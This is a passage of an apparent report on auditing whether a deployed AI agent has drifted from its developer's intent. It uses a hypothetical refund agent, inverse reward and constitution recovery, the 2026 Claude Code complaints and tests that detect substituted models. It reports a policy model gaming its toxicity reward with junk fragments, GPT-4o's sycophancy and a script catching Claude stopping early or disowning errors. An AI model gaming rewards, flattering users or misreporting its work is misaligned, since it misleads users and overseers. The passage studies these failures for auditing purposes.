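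They tested the method on models they had trained themselves with a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward. The recovered reward ranked the trained model's output above the baseline's in 75.2% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. On helpfulness, which is harder to define, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%, so the larger model brought almost no improvement.

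The posterior narrowed in each of the five rounds. Bou and colleagues measured this with the log-determinant of its covariance, which falls as the range of plausible weights shrinks. On toxicity, the log-determinant was −196 for a single-round version of the method and −897 after five rounds. They interpret the drop as a reduction in non-identifiability.

That interpretation needs caution. Accuracy was about the same, at 76.0% for the single round and 75.2% for five. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive at once or in batches, so the extra certainty must come from additional data or from the approximation. A posterior can also become very narrow around a wrong answer. If the true objective is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, the method will still converge on the weighted sum that fits best.

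Training the baseline model with the recovered reward gives better evidence. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to cheat by avoiding toxic words with fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became less toxic at about the same rate as a model trained with the true reward. An auditor without the true reward could still look for such fragments, though training a model just to check an inference is expensive.

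The posterior can also show where not to trust the recovered reward. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the affected outputs. Detection based on the reward's uncertainty scored 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier that used only the outputs scored little better than guessing.

To use this method, an auditor would need two outputs for every prompt, one from the trained model and one from a suitable baseline. The retailer has only one agent's replies. It could generate baseline replies by running the same model without the retailer's prompt, but that comparison would show the effect of the current prompt, not the old one in question. The experiments also used single continuations of about 20 tokens, whereas a refund agent looks up orders and decides over several steps.

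The method recovers the objective that training instilled, which may differ from what anyone intended. Suppose the toxicity classifier had wrongly marked a regional dialect as toxic. A model trained on it would learn to avoid the dialect, and a perfect audit would recover a reward that penalizes it. The audit would describe the model accurately, but it would not show that the developer wanted the dialect penalized.

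More data does not help when all of it has the same bias. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI judge that favors long answers. Without unbiased human ratings to compare with, more judgments from it only make the biased estimate more precise. Frauen and colleagues also point out that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because it gives each item a single score. When the data fit more than one answer, they recommend partial identification, which means reporting the range of answers that the data allow.

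### Recovering written principles from choices

A list of numerical weights would mean little to the retailer's finance team. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, recover principles in plain language instead. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, or constitution, and use it to train a model. The inverse method starts with choices between pairs of texts and looks for principles that explain them:

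1. A language model sees a pair of texts and the preferred one, and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
2. The method groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A model applies each principle to the pairs, voting for the first text, the second, or neither if the principle is not relevant.
5. The method discards principles that rarely apply or that do not help to predict the original choices, and keeps the best of the rest.

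The researchers first tried this on choices they had generated from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles often matched the real ones closely. They then reversed the human choices in a standard dataset, so that the answer people had rejected counted as preferred. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the reversed choices. With one recovered from 324 examples, it agreed with 61% of new reversed choices. The method can therefore pick up preferences that go against the model's own, which matters for an unusual refund policy, but GPT-4o still got many choices wrong. Findeis and colleagues call a recovered constitution a "lossy" compression of the data, and say that different constitutions can fit the same data.

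Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) examined why in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They mainly argue that a list of principles is an incomplete rule because it does not specify what to do when principles conflict. They applied the same lists in two ways. In one, a language model read the principles and chose between the texts. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The table gives averages over three datasets and six model setups. "Refined" means that the researchers discarded weak principles early and rewrote unclear ones.

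| Measure | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly, language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Choices predicted correctly, majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Reconstruction accuracy of about 65% is weak, since guessing would be right half the time. The two ways of applying the original principles also disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the language model had an advantage with the original list because it filled gaps with its own preferences, so some of the accuracy came from the model rather than the written principles.

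The meaning of a single principle depended on which model applied it. When two models agreed that a principle was relevant, they voted the same way only 72% of the time. One model agreed with itself on repeated runs 80.5% of the time, so random variation explains much of the disagreement but not all of it.

The refund agent's instructions have a similar gap. The manager's January messages imply two principles, to refund damaged goods and to refuse returns after 30 days, but they don't settle what to do about a kettle that arrives broken and is returned after 45 days. One model might refund it and another refuse, and either decision could be justified from the list. An auditor who writes down recovered principles should also record which takes priority, or mark the conflict as open. Having two people or models apply the list separately is useful because the cases where they disagree show where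 it is incomplete.

Principles recovered from the agent's own decisions describe the agent, including its faults. Support staff rated 400 of the agent's replies between March and May, and principles recovered from those ratings would instead describe what the staff approved of. That is closer to what the retailer wanted, although the staff may have cared more about politeness than refund limits.

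### Choosing between two rules for the refund agent

An auditor can also write down candidate rules and check how well each fits the logs. As an example with invented figures, suppose the auditor accepts that the retailer had a 30-day limit for change-of-mind claims but does not know whether the 30 days began at delivery (rule A) or at purchase (rule B).

The logs contain 1,400 change-of-mind claims from the 14 weeks before the July change. Both rules give the same answer for 1,330 of them, so those claims cannot help to choose between the rules. The other 70 came from customers who claimed more than 30 days after buying the goods but less than 30 days after receiving them. Rule A requires approval in these cases and rule B requires refusal. The agent approved 40 and refused 30.

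Assume that the agent followed its rule 90% of the time, whichever rule it was. The probability of the 70 decisions is then:

- under rule A, 0.9⁴⁰ × 0.1³⁰
- under rule B, 0.9³⁰ × 0.1⁴⁰

Dividing the first by the second gives (0.9 / 0.1)¹⁰ = 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If the auditor thought the two rules equally likely at the start, the odds now favor rule A by about 3.5 billion to one.

Yet rule A also fits badly. An agent that followed it 90% of the time would match it in about 63 of the 70 cases, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The observed number of matches was 40, roughly nine standard deviations lower. The odds compare rule A only with rule B, so they cannot show that both are wrong.

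The odds of 3.5 billion to one also come mostly from assuming that the agent follows its rule 90% of the time, which the data contradict. If the agent follows its rule with probability p, the odds are (p / (1 − p))¹⁰. The value of p that best fits rule A is 40/70, or 57%, which gives odds of only about 18 to one.

A poor fit like this suggests that the auditor has left out a rule. The January ticket was a request for "fast refunds on small orders", so the auditor might sort the 70 claims by price. Suppose the agent approved nearly all the claims under $50 and refused nearly all the rest. Rule C, which counts from delivery for orders under $50 and from purchase for all others, might then match 66 of the 70 decisions. That is close to the 63 expected from an agent that follows its rule 90% of the time.

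Rule C is promising but not established, because the auditor found it after looking at the claims and it may fit them by luck. It still needs to fit claims that played no part in finding it. Other rules may fit equally well, such as one with a $45 limit if no disputed order cost between $45 and $50. Even if rule C describes the agent perfectly, the retailer may never have wanted it. The ticket is some evidence that the retailer did, because someone wrote the ticket before the agent made any of these decisions.

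### How far past behavior predicts new behavior

A rule or objective that fits every logged decision may still fail when circumstances change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent's decisions in new circumstances. They assume that the agent picks whatever it expects to produce the best result, that the observer can see the results, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match what happens in the setting where the observer watched it.

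In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments that affect each patient's health. Health also depends on blood pressure, which is at a certain level in 40% of patients. The observer knows how often each treatment works for these patients and for everyone else. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds blood pressure at that level, and the observer has to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

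The data are not enough to answer this, because two different models of the world fit them exactly. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI that had learned the first model would behave identically to one that had learned the second until the drug arrives, when the first AI would choose treatment 1 and the second would choose treatment 0.

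Bellot and colleagues then calculate how far apart the AI could rate the treatments. Among the 40% of patients who already had that blood pressure, treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, an advantage of 20 percentage points across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond once the drug changed their blood pressure. At worst for treatment 1, treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 is therefore 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. By the same reasoning, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 is −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8.

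An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one's lowest possible advantage is above zero. Here both treatments' lowest possible advantages are negative, so the AI might choose either. Both figures would be −1 with no data, so the observations provide some information. The table shows how the figures change with the assumptions.

| What the observer knows or assumes | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
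|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and the change is known exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs are only approximately right | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a related goal, not the measured one | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The change is unknown, but 90% of new patients have that blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| The change is completely unknown | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the AI's own measure of health counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does. Without a link like this between the two goals, both figures would be −1. This row is the most worrying for a drift audit, because it is often unclear whether the agent still pursues its assigned goal.

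Observing behavior in several settings narrows the range, especially when someone deliberately changed one of the relevant factors in those settings. So does knowledge of causes, such as knowing that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and health once the observer accounts for a third, measured factor.

Even then, some questions cannot be answered. Under one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have led to an equally good result had that person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behavior in one setting can never show that it considers its decisions unfair in this sense, because any behavior is compatible with a belief that they are fair.

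The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how useful the refund agent's logs would be after a change. Suppose the retailer starts requiring a photograph with every claim. If customers already sent one with 90% of claims, the old logs don't show how the agent would handle the other 10% once they include photographs. If customers sent one with only 40%, that gap grows to 60% of claims, and the agent could treat those claims very differently without contradicting its record. A few weeks of logs from a period when the retailer required photographs from everyone would be more informative than several more months of ordinary logs.

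## Using user expectations and complaints

A system's users can fill some of the gaps in its logs. They may remember what the deployer told them, and they sometimes notice a change that the developer's tests missed. They also complain about systems that haven't changed, so the auditor has to work out what each statement is evidence of.

### Three kinds of expectation

A customer may have expected a refund because the help page offered one, because the retailer's AI agent had refunded a similar claim before, or because refusing seemed unfair. Only the help page is direct evidence of what the retailer intended. The earlier refund is evidence of how the agent behaved, which is useful if early logs are missing. The customer's sense of fairness becomes evidence of intent only if somebody at the retailer adopted it, for instance by replying "good idea, we'll do that" to a suggestion.

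The table gives a neutral question for each kind of expectation, and a leading question to avoid.

| Expectation | What it is evidence of | Ask | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the deployer promised | The deployer's intent at that time | "What had you read or heard about returns before you bought this?" | "Did you know about the 30-day limit?" |
| What users learned from use | The system's earlier behavior | "What happened the last time you asked for a refund?" | "Has the agent become more generous?" |
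| What users would like | Their own wishes | "What should happen to a request like yours?" | "Isn't 30 days too short?" |

Questions about what customers wish for are best asked last, because people who have just said what would be fair may remember past events differently. The interviewer should also ask for the email or screenshot showing the promise, since a customer may be thinking of one made by another shop.

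The agent's own promises, such as telling a customer in May that the retailer accepted returns for 60 days, are part of the disputed behavior, so they are not independent evidence of what the retailer wanted.

Interviewers should not mention that anyone suspects a fault, because what people hear about a system affects how they judge it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six language models. Each person first read a page that described the model accurately, as a more capable model, or as a less capable one. Before using the model, people told it was more capable rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those told it was less capable. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but remained.

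Changes in people's ratings depended on whether the model had met their expectations, and had no clear relation to the quality of the work they produced with it. Measurement error may partly explain the lack of a clear relation, because GPT-5 graded the work and agreed only modestly with human graders. The result still supports hiding the dates from raters. An auditor could show support staff undated pairs of decisions, one from spring and one from autumn, and ask which they would expect from this retailer. Where that is impossible, Morabito and colleagues recommend measuring people's expectations as well as their ratings.

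### The Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In March 2026, users began to report that it had become worse, and several later said they had canceled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026). On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

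| Change | In force | What Anthropic wanted | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits and lower token use, for slightly less intelligence | An agent that seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | One clearing, when the user came back | Clearing on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive |
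| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy output | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort because, at the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. The company announced the change in a dialog box and later added reminders that users could switch back, but most stayed on medium. It restored the high setting after users said they preferred higher intelligence by default and would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

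For almost five weeks, Anthropic intended this lower effort setting, but it was not what users had learned to expect since February. Anthropic called it the wrong tradeoff only later, in April. An auditor who inferred the intended setting for March from the complaints would have concluded that it was "high", which was correct for February and after April 7 but wrong for March. By this report's definitions, the lower effort was a behavioral change but not drift from the developer's intent.

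Claude Code cleared old reasoning more often than Anthropic intended. It normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, to make the session cheaper to resume, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was deleted.

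The instruction to write less is a mixed case because Anthropic intended the shorter text but not the loss of coding quality. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing did not reveal the 3% drop in quality, which the company found only when it removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

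Users detected a real decline before Anthropic could confirm it. The company began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its staff often used different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026), and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic credits the eventual fixes to users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

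### What Laurenzo's log analysis got right

The most widely shared complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. She filed an issue on Claude Code's public bug tracker on April 2, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Claude wrote the issue's analysis using the logs of one heavy user, Ben Vanik, who also published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The analysis covers 6,852 sessions, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1.

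| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A script that blocked Claude from stopping early or disowning errors also fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8, and never before that date. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Vanik added each phrase the script searched for after a specific incident, so it was designed to find the later period's faults.

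Laurenzo's issue attributed the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. In Vanik's logs, the share of hidden reasoning rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 100% on March 12. It passed 50% on March 8, the day a separate report of a drop in quality appeared.

Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied that the update changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned. Transcripts on a user's computer omit hidden reasoning, so Claude may have taken its absence as evidence that the reasoning had stopped. The lower default effort took effect on March 4, a day before the hiding began. Because the two updates came in the same week, it was impossible to tell from the dates which one was responsible.

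The issue's broader claim, that Claude was reasoning less, was closer to the truth, because lower effort means less reasoning. The analysis also estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block. Where both were visible, the signature had a correlation of 0.97 with the reasoning's length. By this estimate, typical reasoning was already 67% shorter in late February than at the start of the month.

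None of the three confirmed changes explains that earlier fall. Files read per edit dropped from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking, a setting in which the model adjusts how long it reasons, which became the default on February 9. In another discussion, users understood Cherny to be describing a fault in which adaptive thinking gave some turns too little reasoning. Anthropic's April 23 account does not include such a fault.

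Vanik's own work had changed too. He ran at most three sessions at a time in February but ten or more in March, across ten projects, and his requests to the model rose about 80-fold. Claude had deleted most of his January logs. The percentages in the analysis imply a baseline of about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the March period. The logs are good evidence that Claude worked differently for Vanik in March, but they can't show how much of the difference came from Anthropic's changes.

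### Why users may prefer an unintended change

In the Claude Code case, users disliked a change that the developer had intended, whereas ChatGPT users a year earlier had liked a change that OpenAI came to regret. OpenAI released that change, an update to GPT-4o, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

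In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave a fuller account. The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those already used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

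Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the user results were positive.

OpenAI's written specification, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, so there was little doubt about what the company intended. Without that document, an auditor who relied on the ratings might have concluded that the company wanted the new behavior. OpenAI does not say how much the ratings contributed to the new behavior, and its account of the cause is an early assessment.

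After two days of monitoring user feedback and other signals from the full release, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. But a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked one answer, not that they would want a model that always answers that way.

The same bias could affect the refund agent. A customer who gets a refund on boots after 45 days will probably rate the conversation highly. If the employee who replaced the prompt was trying to raise satisfaction scores, any wording that made the agent more generous would have looked like an improvement. High ratings in the autumn are therefore weak evidence that the retailer wanted the agent to behave as it did.

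### Ratings can fall when the system stays the same

People's standards also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can prefer either answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad. The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

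For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. In 2024, however, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. A simple model explains how both can be true. If a voter sees answers of quality q₁ and q₂ and will accept nothing below a threshold r, the voter rejects both when:

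max(q₁, q₂) < r

Raising r produces more rejections, but it need not affect which answer the voter prefers.

The trend was just as strong when Chen and colleagues followed the same voters over time, at 1.90 points a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher from the start. Accounting for the type and difficulty of the prompts made little difference, although the data did not include the prompts' text. The researchers cannot determine from this study whether voters raised their standards or became better at noticing flaws, and people who visit such a website may not be typical users.

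The researchers also corrected for the trend. Of 18 models with enough votes, 17 appeared to get significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month.

An auditor can do something similar with saved replies. Suppose support staff found 80% of the refund agent's replies acceptable in March but only 70% in October. The auditor mixes the March replies in with the October ones, without dates, and the staff now accept 73% of them. All these figures are invented. The change in the agent is then:

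(70 − 80) − (73 − 80) = −3 points

The other 7 points come from the staff, who have become harder to please.

An unchanged system can also become less useful to people because they start asking for different things. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares models trained on earlier prompts with models trained on prompts like those in the test. The longer the time between a model's training prompts and the test prompts, the more its answers tended to lose to the better-matched model's. Users who complain in this situation are right that the answers have become less useful to them.

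### Correcting for who complains

Customers hardly ever complain when the agent pays a claim it should have refused, so complaints miss the errors that worry finance.

The table uses the two sets of 2,000 requests that the auditor compared earlier. Suppose 20% of the customers whose change-of-mind claims the agent refused went on to complain. The auditor also draws 100 approved and 100 refused claims at random from each period. Staff who don't know which period a claim came from check it against a 30-day limit, counted from purchase in this example. All the figures are invented.

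| Change-of-mind claims | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 660 |
| Refused | 700 | 440 |
| Complaints | 140 | 88 |
| Wrongly approved (share of sample, estimated total) | 8%, 56 | 20%, 132 |
| Wrongly refused (share of sample, estimated total) | 5%, 35 | 5%, 22 |
| All wrong decisions (estimated total) | 91 | 154 |

Complaints fell by 37% while the estimated number of wrong decisions rose by more than two-thirds. A manager who saw only the complaints would have thought the agent was improving. With samples of 100, each percentage could be off by several points, so the auditor might check more of the approved claims. The result also depends on the 30-day limit, which is part of the reconstruction of the intended behavior.

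**Publicity.** Press coverage and shared posts can make complaints peak at a different time from the fault. From April 10 to April 16, none of the three confirmed Claude Code changes was in effect for users with the latest version. During that week, an April 11 Reddit post about Laurenzo's analysis reached a score of 2,179, according to AI Signal (2026). *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints on April 14, and Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) followed two days later. An auditor who dated the decline by its publicity would have chosen a week when none of those changes was in effect for up-to-date users.

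The auditor should date each complaint by when the conversation it describes took place, not by when the customer posted it. Complaints from before the first widely shared post deserve more weight, as do private messages from people who probably had not seen it. Publicity can also change the mix of inputs. For example, if a bargain-hunting forum reported that the retailer refunds anything, more customers might send in late claims.

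A count of hostile posts means little without an earlier count from the same forum, because users there may already have been hostile. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 Reddit posts about AI chat systems from October 2022 to December 2025. Of the posts whose attitude they measured, 38% were negative and 20% positive. The negative share for OpenAI rose from 27% to 46%, while for Anthropic it fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025.

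Even a sudden shift in sentiment may have little to do with a system's behavior. After the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that people were discussing censorship and access as well as reliability.

People often join a complaint without having seen the same fault. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a forum thread about OpenAI's programming agent Codex, some people wrote that the program kept hanging, one asked whether there was an outage, others complained of poor work, and several just agreed. An auditor who counted these replies as reports of one problem would overstate the evidence for it.

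Complaints are more useful if the auditor sorts them by specific fault and counts only those with a detail the writer could not have copied, such as an order number or a transcript, so that each one can be looked up in the logs. Two customers who separately describe the agent counting days from the wrong date give the auditor more to test than ten who repeat a phrase from a popular post, since those ten may amount to one observation.

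A complaint may be right even if an investigation fails to confirm it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team at OpenAI, October 2025) reported no single large fault that explained a steady decline in Codex, only shifts in behavior and several smaller problems. According to johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, in January 2026 a user traced another fault to a release from October 1, a month before that report. It isn't clear how many of the original complaints this fault explains.

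## Comparing with similar deployments

All the evidence so far comes from the refund agent itself or from people who built or used it. Other retailers' refund agents offer an outside comparison. If they also became more generous over the summer, the cause probably lies outside this retailer.

Software engineers have long compared similar cases to find faults when they had no specification. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler and colleagues inferred coding rules from what most of a program's code did. If a program releases a lock after taking it in 999 of 1,000 places, the remaining place is probably a mistake, even if nobody wrote the rule down. PeerPressure, a 2004 system for diagnosing faulty Windows computers, compared a faulty machine's settings with those of many other machines to find the likely cause. Both methods assume that most of the cases they compare are correct, which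 is riskier to assume for AI agents because many of them may run the same model.

### Choosing fair peers

A peer deployment should resemble the agent in its task, model version, permissions and customers. The table uses invented examples to show what happens when one of these differs. The table also includes the retailer's written policy, since a peer may have one.

| What should match | Mismatch | Effect on the comparison |
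|---|---|---|
| Task | The peer's agent can offer an exchange instead of a refund | It approves fewer refunds without being any stricter |
| Model version | The peer still runs last year's model | A change caused by a model update looks like something only this retailer did |
| Permissions | The peer's agent passes claims above $50 to staff | Its approval rate covers only cheap orders, which it may treat more leniently |
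| Customers and goods | The peer sells clothes, and most customers return them within days | Even a strict agent approves most claims |
| Written policy | The peer allows returns for 60 days | Its agent correctly pays claims that this retailer may want refused |

Few peers will match on every row. A mismatch that stays the same all year matters less if the auditor compares changes instead of levels. The clothes shop's approval rate is a poor guide to what this retailer's rate should be, but a sudden rise at both shops in the same month would still be informative.

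Retailers are unlikely to hand over their logs. A software company that supplies the same agent to many shops, or a group that owns several brands, may be more willing to help. Weekly counts of claims and approvals, split by the customer's reason, are enough, and they don't have to identify anyone. The auditor should choose the deployments to compare before seeing their rates, to avoid picking the ones that support a theory.

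### Checking which model a peer runs

The operator of a similar deployment may be wrong about which model it uses, especially if the operator buys access through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers and found that 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's service and about 37% through the resellers.

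Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the first formal version of such a check for language-model services. It is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source:

1. Send the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, which acts as the reference.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which both answers have the same token or character.
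3. Average these counts for pairs from the reference (A), pairs from the service (B) and pairs with one answer from each (C), and calculate A + B − 2C.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and repeat the calculation, to see how large a result chance alone can produce.

The result of the third step estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. If the service runs the reference model, mixed pairs match as often as the others and the result is close to zero. If A is 12, B is 14 and C is 9, the result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8, and the auditor would check how often shuffling produces a value that large.

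In simulations with 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as compressed weights and hidden watermarks. It was much worse at detecting weights stored at half precision, a common and usually minor change.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using the weights Meta had published as the reference. Eleven endpoints gave significantly different output. The output of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the reference about as much as that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the output.

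*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. A local copy of the model generates 100 answers to the same prompt, and the test ranks the service's answer among them by how predictable each answer is under the local model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Clustering at one end over many prompts indicates a difference.

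The rank-based test reliably detected hidden prompts meant to remove a model's safety limits, but it mostly missed mild compression. It was less prone to errors caused by formatting than the earlier test. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the earlier test flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the earlier test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

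Both tests usually compare a service with one reference setup, although honest companies run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by first finding the temperature at which a batch of answers looks most normal for the claimed model. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely and compares that number with the counts that a range of legitimate setups would produce.

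With 200 requests, Mei and colleagues' test usually detected a service that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, which the test caught between 0% and 69% of the time, depending on which company served it and how long the answers were. The test wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. In a similar comparison, the two earlier tests detected none of these 10% substitutions, but Mei and colleagues had adapted both themselves.

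Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to make simple choices, such as picking a random number or color. Models favor different answers, so the pattern of choices acts as a fingerprint. The test needs 250 requests and cost less than five cents per audit on the four models they priced. The reference answers can come from the developer's own service, so an auditor could use the test on closed models without a copy of the weights.

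These tests cannot easily compare two finished refund agents, because each retailer writes its own system prompt. When an endpoint added its own system prompt, Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Miao and colleagues changed prompts and settings without changing the model. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as a long but irrelevant context. Each peer should therefore run the test directly on its model, without the retailer's prompt and tools.

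A failed test shows that the model or its configuration differs from the reference. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), text alone cannot prove which component changed or whether anyone meant to change it. Passing does not show that the reference behaves as intended, because a service that faithfully ran Meta's published weights would pass even if those weights had a fault. The reference can also be an earlier sample from the same service, as in B3IT, but then the test only detects changes since that sample.

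### The refund agent and eleven peers

Suppose the auditor finds eleven retailers whose agents do the same job on the same model. All the figures in this example are invented. The peers now approve the following shares of change-of-mind claims:

49%, 52%, 54%, 55%, 57%, 58%, 60%, 61%, 62%, 64%, 71%

The median is 58%. To measure the spread, the auditor calculates how far each rate is from 58% and takes the median of those distances. This median absolute deviation is 4 points. It is useful for small groups because one extreme peer, such as the retailer at 71%, hardly affects it. For normally distributed data, multiplying it by about 1.48 gives the standard deviation, here about 6 points. The refund agent's 60% is 2 points above the median, so it is ordinary for this group.

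Before June, the same eleven peers, in the same order, approved:

41%, 43%, 45%, 46%, 48%, 49%, 50%, 51%, 53%, 57%, 62%

The peers' median rate was 49%, and the refund agent's rate was 50%. Every peer's rate then rose by 7 to 10 points, with a median rise of 9. The agent's rate rose by 10 points, 1 more than the median. That gap is smaller than the 2-point standard error of the agent's rise, so there is no sign that the agent changed more than its peers.

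Comparing changes is more informative here than comparing levels. If the peers had stayed at their spring rates, the agent's 60% would have been 11 points above their median. Retailers differ so much that this is less than two standard deviations, and an auditor looking only at levels might have ignored it. A 10-point rise at one retailer and none at the other eleven would have been much easier to notice.

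**Looking for the shared cause.** Twelve retailers are unlikely to have separately made changes with such similar effects. Since they all use the same model, an update to it is the obvious candidate. The update may have had nothing to do with refunds. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming data, their test detected a difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles. A change at a shared supplier could also affect all twelve retailers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on interviews, warns that a fault in a vendor's underlying agent can spread to all its clients.

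The customers may also have changed. A popular post about how to word a refund claim could raise approvals at every shop without any change to the model. The auditor can check for this by replaying old requests, or by finding a similar retailer that stayed on the old model version. If approvals at that retailer didn't rise, the update is the more likely cause. If they also rose by 9 points, the auditor should look for something that affected all the shops.

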